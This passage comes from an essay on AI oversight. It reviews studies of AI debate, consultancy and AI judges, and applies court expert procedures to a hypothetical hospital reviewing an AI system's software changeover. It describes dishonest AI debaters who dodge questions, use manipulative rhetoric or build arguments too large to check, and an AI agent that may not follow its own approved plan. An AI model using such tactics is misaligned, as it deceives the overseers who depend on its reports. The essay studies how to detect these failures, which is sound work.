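People's answers did not improve after consultancy, which is roughly what the design would produce if people could not tell good advice from bad. A consultant who argues for each answer equally often, and is equally persuasive either way, will lead about as many people into error as out of it. The debate result is more informative because readers saw the case for both answers and, on balance, moved toward the right one.

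Debate's advantage is less certain than it appears from the headline figures, because the debate group happened to start 10 percentage points lower. If some participants were guessing, a group that had guessed unluckily would tend to improve on a second attempt even without useful advice. The groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, with a rough 95 per cent margin of error of 15 points either way. The changes within each group are stronger evidence for debate than the final scores.

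An accuracy of 57.6 per cent is also low for a choice between two answers. Among the 45 people in the debate group who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, so most of them still chose the wrong answer.

These judges may have done worse than those in the story experiments partly because they couldn't check the debaters' claims. In the supersonic debate, one side pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial flights in 1976, while the other denied that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. A participant who remembered Concorde could tell which side was right, but the others had no way to check because the rules forbade looking it up. The experiments also used different participants and questions, so this explanation is only plausible.

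Carro and colleagues also gave the questions to AI models without any debate. Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93 per cent. A person who had copied either model's answer would have done much better than the people who read a debate. Comparing debate only with an assigned consultant misses this large difference. Debate still has a purpose, since its inventors wanted a method that would work even when nobody could trust an AI system to report what it knew.

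### Voting, discussion and confidence

The voting figures come from a later analysis. Carro and colleagues took people who had separately read the same debate, assigned them to groups of three solely for the analysis, and counted each group's votes. In the weighted version, votes from people who reported more confidence counted for more. The method required no discussion among group members.

Most of the improvement came from the debate. If three people are each right 60 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, the chance that at least two are right is:

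0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

Voting would therefore add about 5 percentage points to what each person had achieved alone, or less if the same misleading argument had fooled all three.

In a separate part of the experiment, small groups of participants discussed the question in a chat room after reading the debate. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63 per cent before it and 62 per cent after.

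Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy after debate than after consultancy. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61 per cent chose the right answer, compared with 74 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. Someone relying on these judgements could check the less confident ones further, although about a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

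The debaters in these experiments mostly used ordinary arguments. But in a study of 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that judgements shifted 8.6 percentage points toward the side using manipulative rhetoric (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026).

### When AI models are the judges

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a decline that was not quite statistically significant, and also did worse after consultancy. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 per cent after debate.

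The AI judges had less room to improve than the human judges because they could already answer many of the questions correctly. The researchers therefore instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50 per cent. Debate then helped some models but not others. These results are hard to apply to people, because an AI judge told both to hold a belief and to change it for good reasons may only be responding to conflicting instructions.

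When panels of AI judges were copies of the same model, those in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view during discussion, even when the minority was right. Requiring three copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent on seven-member panels that mixed different models. But these panels also contained models playing different characters, so it's unclear which kind of variety helped.

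In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had an AI model propose a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, played by the same model, chose whether to agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model then judged whether it was correct. The study compared this with an open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution and there was no critic.

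The critic is closer to a neutral checker than to a rival party expert. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker one, it improved judging by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in those pairings. The critic made no clear difference in the other two.

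Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions for success. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In one unsuccessful pairing, reviewers found that the judge had done its own checking for 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but for only 16 to 31 per cent when it had one. Brekke and colleagues' mock jurors similarly paid less attention to what an expert said when the court had appointed the expert. Elasky and colleagues' two conditions rest on only five pairings, so they are better treated as a hypothesis than as a rule.

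Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and letting the critic and the proposer reply to each other made no measurable difference. This suggests that one independent check can be enough when the judge can test the objection, for example by running a program on the input that supposedly breaks it. It is less clear that this would be enough for the warehouse judge, who cannot test a claim about cold steel.

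The study compared having a critic with having none, so it doesn't show whether a critic free to agree is better than one assigned to object. The critic and proposer were also copies of the same model, so they could miss the same errors. When the critic was wrong, it had usually approved a bad solution rather than invented a fault in a good one.

### People with an adviser that takes no assigned side

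*Confirmation bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), reports the experiment with human judges that comes closest to consulting a neutral expert. The researchers gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an AI model that had no assigned side, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Before the experiment, the AI had been asked the questions directly and had answered three of each person's four correctly.

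Half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before questioning the model. The other half only questioned the model. The first group resembles a judge who hears both sides before consulting a neutral expert, except that both sides and the expert were AI models from the same developer.

| Who answered | Right |
|---|---|
| People before consulting the AI | 55% |
| People who only questioned the AI | 69% |
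| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The AI alone | 75% |

Consulting the AI helped people a great deal, but they would have done slightly better by always accepting its original answer. Reading both arguments did not produce a statistically significant improvement overall, but it made people less inclined to follow the AI and more accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong. The researchers had not planned the comparison on those questions, so it needs repeating. People who read both arguments also gave somewhat less accurate probabilities for their answers than the other group did.

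The earlier formula explains why supervision failed to improve on the AI. Across both groups, participants were right in 72 of the 192 cases in which the AI's original answer was wrong, or about 38 per cent. Their overall accuracy of 71 per cent implies that they were right in about 82 per cent of the cases in which it was right:

0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.38 = 0.71

Compared with copying the AI's answers, people gained about 9 percentage points of accuracy by correcting its mistakes and lost about 13 by rejecting its right answers. A reviewer improves on an adviser only when the gain is larger than the loss, which becomes harder as the adviser gets better because there are fewer mistakes left to correct. But a reviewer who knows that wrong approvals are much more harmful than wrong rejections might still accept the loss in overall accuracy.

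Some participants found mistakes by questioning the AI. In 40 of the 72 successful cases, they drew contradictory answers from it, pieced the right answer together from its replies, or both. In another 20, the AI gave better advice during the conversation than when the researchers first asked it.

Independent research does not reliably prevent deference either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who checked an AI's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Part of that advantage probably came from people answering the questions they already knew and accepting the AI's answers to the rest. This strategy becomes less useful as AI systems learn more of what people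 know.

None of these experiments gave some people a neutral adviser and others two opposed advisers, then compared their accuracy on the same questions. None added a separate neutral adviser to a full debate before a human judge. Recchia and colleagues tested a model with no assigned side both alone and alongside opposing arguments, but no group heard only the opposing arguments. Elasky and colleagues used a critic that could agree or disagree, but only AI models judged its work.

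A direct test would randomly assign people to a neutral adviser, two opposing advisers, or all three, and would report results separately for the questions the neutral adviser got wrong. It would need more participants in each arrangement than Carro and colleagues had. Each group would need about 250 people, each judging one question, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 75 and 85 per cent accuracy.

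## What the court arrangements would mean for reviewing an AI plan

Nobody has tested the four court arrangements on people who must approve or reject an AI system's plan. Predictions of how well they would work for this task are inferred from the courts' experience and from experiments on narrower questions. The table compares the arrangements as courts use them.

| | Rival party experts | Court-appointed expert | Single joint expert | Concurrent evidence |
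|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the expert | Each side | The judge, sometimes from the parties' nominations | Both sides, or the judge if they cannot agree | Each side |
| Who pays | Each side pays its own | In most civil cases, the parties, in shares the judge sets | Both sides | Each side pays its own |
| Who frames the question | Each side's lawyers | The judge | Both sides, in letters that each can see | Ideally both sides, by agreement |
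| How errors come to light | Cross-examination and the rival expert | Cross-examination and any party experts | Written questions, and sometimes a second expert | The other expert's replies, and the lawyers' questions |
| What the decision-maker sees | Two opposed reports | One neutral report, often beside the parties' reports | Usually one report with written answers | A list of agreements and disputes, then a discussion |
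| Typical failure | Two selected extremes look evenly matched | The court follows an opinion that nobody has tested hard | The judge never hears that specialists disagree | A confident expert prevails, or both remain unshaken |

A hospital or a town could also combine these arrangements, for example by questioning a neutral reviewer together with the rival advisers.

### A hospital's weekend changeover

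In a hypothetical case, an AI system proposes to replace a hospital's drug-ordering software between Friday evening and Monday morning. The operations director, who must approve or reject the plan, is a lay reviewer because she cannot read code. According to the AI system's account, the hospital could reverse the change at any point because it would keep a full copy of the old software and its data. According to a second account, which another AI system wrote at the pharmacy's request, reversing the change would lose some records.

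With only these rival accounts, the director has two long documents that cite log files and lines of code. She can check ordinary facts, such as whether the hospital's last backup succeeded, and can ask each adviser what "reverse" means. But she may also mistake a fluent style or the presence of citations for a sign of accuracy, as people did in research that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites.

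The director also can't tell how either side obtained its account. A lawyer pays a substantial fee for each engineer consulted, but another AI opinion costs very little, so shopping for a favourable one could become much more common. Suppose that AI reviewers wrongly object to a sound plan 10 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes. Somebody who asks ten of them will get at least one objection with a probability of:

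1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

A vendor could shop for reassurance about a bad plan in the same way. The hospital could protect itself by automatically recording every request for an opinion, which would be easier than getting lawyers to disclose every expert they consulted.

If the hospital instead appoints a neutral reviewer, the director writes the question. She could ask which drug orders would be missing if staff returned to the old software at 6 p.m. on Sunday. The reviewer finds that doctors place about 2,000 orders over a weekend, and that Friday's copy of the data would contain none of them. The plan saves them in a separate file, which the old software is supposed to read. The reviewer loads 200 past orders from such a file into a spare copy of the old software. Ten of them, all for doses that taper over several days, lose their later steps.

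The director and a pharmacist can look at those ten orders without needing to read code. If the reviewer had reported only that the risk was low, the director would have had nothing to check and would probably have deferred. The neutral reviewer helps most here by running a test that nobody had run, as the court's expert did in the American dispute over a school on a possible seismic fault. The director should still ask whether other qualified reviewers could disagree, as Judge Pointer asked his science panel.

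Under the English arrangement, one reviewer answers both sides' questions. The proposing system asks whether the separate file would contain every weekend order, and the reviewer answers yes. The pharmacy's adviser asks whether the old software can read tapering doses from that file, and the reviewer answers that, according to the manual, it can. Both sides see all the questions, and the director can see that the second answer relies on a manual rather than a test. But if the pharmacy's adviser had not thought of tapering doses, the report might never have mentioned them. This arrangement needs few resources, but its value depends heavily on what the two sides ask.

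Under the Australian arrangement, the two advisers first exchange views and write a joint report:

| Question | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff restore the old software? | Agreed: yes, in two hours | A restoration in March |
| Would Friday's copy include the weekend's orders? | Agreed: no, about 2,000 would be missing | Pharmacy records |
| Would the separate file include them? | Agreed: yes | The design of the new software |
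| Could the old software read tapering doses from that file? | Disputed | The proposing system cites the manual, and the pharmacy's adviser cites a fault report from another hospital |

Much of the original dispute is gone, because the advisers were talking about different things. One meant that the hospital could restore the software, and the other meant that the hospital would lose orders. In the joint session, the proposing system replies that an update fixed the reported fault. The pharmacy's adviser asks which version the hospital uses. The director can check this by reading the version number on a screen, and finds that the hospital never installed the update.

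A joint report makes the dispute easier to follow, but that may not lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a test of an interface that set out a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. Two AI advisers might also agree too readily. The hospital could have each file its answers before reading the other's, so the director could see which had changed position and ask why.

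### Rules of evidence and explicit checks

Courts also restrict what the two sides may present to a jury. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe argues in *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* that these restrictions could help in designing debates between AI systems, because trials also have high stakes and leave the decision to people. American courts admit relevant evidence unless a rule excludes it, and many exclusions exist because people misjudge certain kinds of evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 403, for example, lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Other rules limit the use of character evidence and out-of-court statements.

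O'Keefe suggests training AI debaters to avoid certain kinds of argument, or having a mediator remove those arguments before the judge sees them. At the hospital, a rule against second-hand statements might stop an adviser from citing the approval of another AI system that nobody can question. A mediator would be harder to arrange, because the mediator must be able to recognise misleading technical arguments, and the director would have to trust that person or system too.

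A reader of O'Keefe's article asked why anyone should think the rules had evolved toward truth, since the people who changed them could have been wrong about which evidence misleads. O'Keefe replied that truth is the rules' stated goal and explains most of them, with a few exceptions such as the rule that protects a client's communications with a lawyer. His reply is better evidence of the rules' purpose than of their effectiveness. AI researchers could test a rule directly by running debates with and without it on questions whose answers they know.

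Some early debate experiments ran into problems that trial lawyers would recognise. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated confusing physics questions before a judge who did not know the answer. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers therefore made debaters narrow the argument to one disputed claim. They also let each debater cross-examine separate copies of the opponent that could not communicate with each other.

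The director could put the same question about tapering doses to several copies of the proposing system, whereas a court cannot copy a witness. She would not need technical knowledge to recognise contradictory answers as a warning. Agreement would be less informative, because every copy could make the same mistake.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a stricter protocol, in which a person accepts an AI system's claim only after enough checks have passed. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or if the limit on the number of checks is reached first. A check counts only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however the AI system answers. Choosing the items to check at random from a complete list can provide that chance.

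Let *q* be the highest chance that a bad plan passes a correctly performed check, and *c* the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. The chance that a bad plan passes one check is then at most:

1 − c × (1 − q)

Suppose a reversal would damage at least one order in twenty, so *q* is 0.95. A pharmacist compares randomly chosen restored orders with the originals and gets each comparison right 90 per cent of the time. A bad plan then has at most a 0.955 probability of passing each check. The pharmacist could probably do 66 checks in an afternoon, and a bad plan would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all.

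Rare faults are much harder to catch this way. Zhang and colleagues calculate that for a list of 100 requirements, with the same 90 per cent reliability, a person would need to see more than 300 random checks pass to reach the same standard. If only one requirement fails, checking all 100 in order would be quicker and would catch the failure 90 per cent of the time.

The pharmacist's mistakes can also lead the hospital to reject a good plan. If she wrongly reports damage in one check in a hundred, a good plan will pass all 66 checks only about half the time. The hospital would want a second person to look at any failed check before rejecting the plan. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people can perform such checks reliably.

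### Judging something that has not happened

Courts mostly rule on past events, but the director must judge what would happen if the plan went ahead. This is partly an advantage, because the hospital can rehearse the changeover on a copy of its data or start with a single ward.

A rehearsal can't reproduce everything that might go wrong on the night, and the AI system may not follow its own plan. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) relied heavily on an agent's plan when they reviewed its work, and assumed the agent had followed it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that approving a high-level plan cannot catch low-level errors, and that people must also be able to pause the work, revoke the system's access and restore a safe state. The director could therefore approve the changeover in stages. On Friday night, for example,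 staff would compare the number of orders in the old and new software before the AI system could continue.

The civil standard of proof would also suit the hospital badly, because it treats the two possible mistakes as equally serious. Suppose that keeping the old software for another month would lead to three harmful drug errors, while a failed changeover would lead to forty. If the changeover fails with probability *p*, approving it now makes sense only if:

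40 × p < 3, or p < 0.075

The hospital would need evidence that the plan's chance of failure was below 7.5 per cent, so it would not be nearly enough for an adviser to show that the plan would probably succeed. Real estimates of harm would be rough, but they would still give the director a better standard than "more likely than not".

### Advisers without careers

A human expert who misleads a court risks published criticism, losing work and perhaps losing a professional licence. An AI adviser has no comparable career to lose, although the company that sells it has a reputation to protect. The hospital could make the company pay for losses from bad advice, but it would still need a way to judge the advice before acting on it.

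Track records, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence about an expert, could partly make up for this. A group of hospitals could test AI advisers on a hundred past software changes with known results and record how often each adviser was right. The director would then know more about her adviser's reliability than most judges know about an expert's. The test would have to use unpublished changes, because the outcomes of published ones might be in an AI system's training data.

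### Agreement between similar systems

Two engineers from the same profession can make the same mistake, as the arson investigators did. AI advisers may share more mistakes, because different companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different providers.

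The same pattern appears in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that they always erred together. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have done by chance. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information about the average error rate:

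number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

On this measure, three agreeing advisers count for less than two independent ones. The correlation may partly reflect mistakes in the answer key, since three good advisers would all appear wrong whenever the key was wrong. That would matter most for models that rarely err.

Forecasts are closer to the director's problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models 568 questions about events whose outcomes he knew, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. He cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation must come from events that nobody could have predicted. If two perfectly calibrated forecasters both give an event a 70 per cent chance, their errors will be identical whatever happens. Even so, the gap suggests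 that the director would gain less from a second AI forecast than from a second person's.

Mixing different kinds of model helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, but the accuracy of its majority vote rose only from 90 to 91.5 per cent. A rehearsal would probably protect the hospital better than another AI adviser, because a rehearsal does not depend on what any model learned.

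Objections deserve more attention than a majority vote gives them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. Somebody who only counted votes would often have discarded the right answer. The director could not tell from the votes which model to believe, but a lone objection might still point her to something worth testing.

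### Arguments too large to check

The gap in ability between an AI system and the director may eventually exceed the gap between an engineer and a judge. A patient engineer can usually explain a calculation in steps that a judge can at least partly follow, but an AI system might produce an argument that nobody could follow in the time available.

Simulations by Zhang and colleagues suggest that questioning can quickly lose its value as the problems get harder. One AI model defended an answer and a smaller model questioned it. On a set of graduate-level science problems, the smaller model accepted 67 per cent of the right initial answers and 15 per cent of the wrong ones unchanged. On a harder set, it accepted 25 per cent of the right ones and 32 per cent of the wrong ones. No people took part, and other pairs of models did better on the harder set, so these figures can't show where a human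 reviewer would start to fail.

Barnes and colleagues encountered a related problem in 2019. A dishonest debater could make an argument so large that the honest debater could not find the flaw, despite knowing there was one. Under their rules at the time, the argument then stood. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government research institute UK AISI, still lists a solution to such obfuscated arguments among the things debate would need, along with good human input. The sketch claims enough safety only for low-stakes contexts, which probably excludes a weekend without reliable drug orders.

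The hospital could respond by disregarding any argument that the advisers cannot break into checkable steps, though it would lose some good plans this way. It should also have the director write down her questions before she reads the AI system's account. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a reviewer may anchor on an agent's framing and then check whether the work fits that framing rather than whether the claim is valid.

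### When the dispute stays unresolved

A court can rely on the burden of proof when a dispute stays unresolved. In *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (House of Lords, 1985), where a ship sank in calm seas, the insurers did not have to prove their own explanation. Likewise, the pharmacy's adviser should not have to prove that the hospital would lose orders, because the AI system is proposing the change.

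The director has no burden of proof to fall back on unless the hospital creates one, which it could do with a rule that a plan does not go ahead while a serious dispute about it remains unresolved. The hospital should write this rule down before any plan arrives. In a case about coffee shipments, Lord Sumption of the UK Supreme Court observed that courts very rarely decide facts on the burden of proof, because the judge can usually find some persuasive evidence, however slight. A director with a Friday deadline may be just as ready to find a reason to approve the plan.

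She could also conclude that the plan is safe because an objection to it failed. The Court of Appeal held in *Ide v ATB Sales Ltd and Another* that a judge with two plausible explanations of an event can usually accept one after rejecting the other. That works when the two explanations cover the realistic possibilities. A changeover can fail in ways that neither adviser has mentioned, so disproving the objection about tapering doses would rule out only that danger.

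Under a simple default rule, however, any objection could block a useful plan. Environmental courts have dealt with a similar problem when deciding whether to allow building projects whose harm is uncertain. *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle* (Preston, 2017) explains the approach of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, where Preston was chief judge. An objector must first establish a threat of serious or irreversible damage and considerable scientific uncertainty about it. The threat must be scientifically plausible, even if only a minority of scientists think it is. The developer must then show that the threat does not exist or is negligible.

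Preston applied this test himself in 2006, when residents of a Sydney suburb objected to a mobile-phone base station. According to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), they feared that its radiation would harm their health. The court found no threat of serious damage because the expected exposure was far below the safety standard, so the burden of proof did not shift.

The legal scholar Jacqueline Peel has criticised the plausibility requirement for excluding dangers that science has not yet recognised. Preston replies that without it, any allegation of serious harm could lead to a blanket ban. His answer seems stronger for AI plans, since objections may take almost no effort to produce. But the director cannot judge technical plausibility herself. The hospital could instead require an objection to name the harm, explain how it would happen and propose a test that could show whether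 it was real. Some true objections would fail this requirement because nobody could think of a test, so the hospital might waive it where patients could die.

A developer who fails to disprove the threat does not automatically lose. The court assumes that the damage will occur, then weighs it against the project's benefits and considers precautions in proportion to the risk. Delay also does harm, because the old software would go on causing drug errors.

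The pharmacy's objection would meet all three requirements, because it is specific to tapering doses, is based on a known fault and can be settled by loading some orders into a spare copy of the old software. The proposing system would then have to show that the test succeeds. If nobody can run the test before Friday, the director could postpone the changeover, or let it go ahead on condition that staff print every tapering prescription (about 100 of the weekend's 2,000 orders) so that they could re-enter them by hand if the changeover were reversed.
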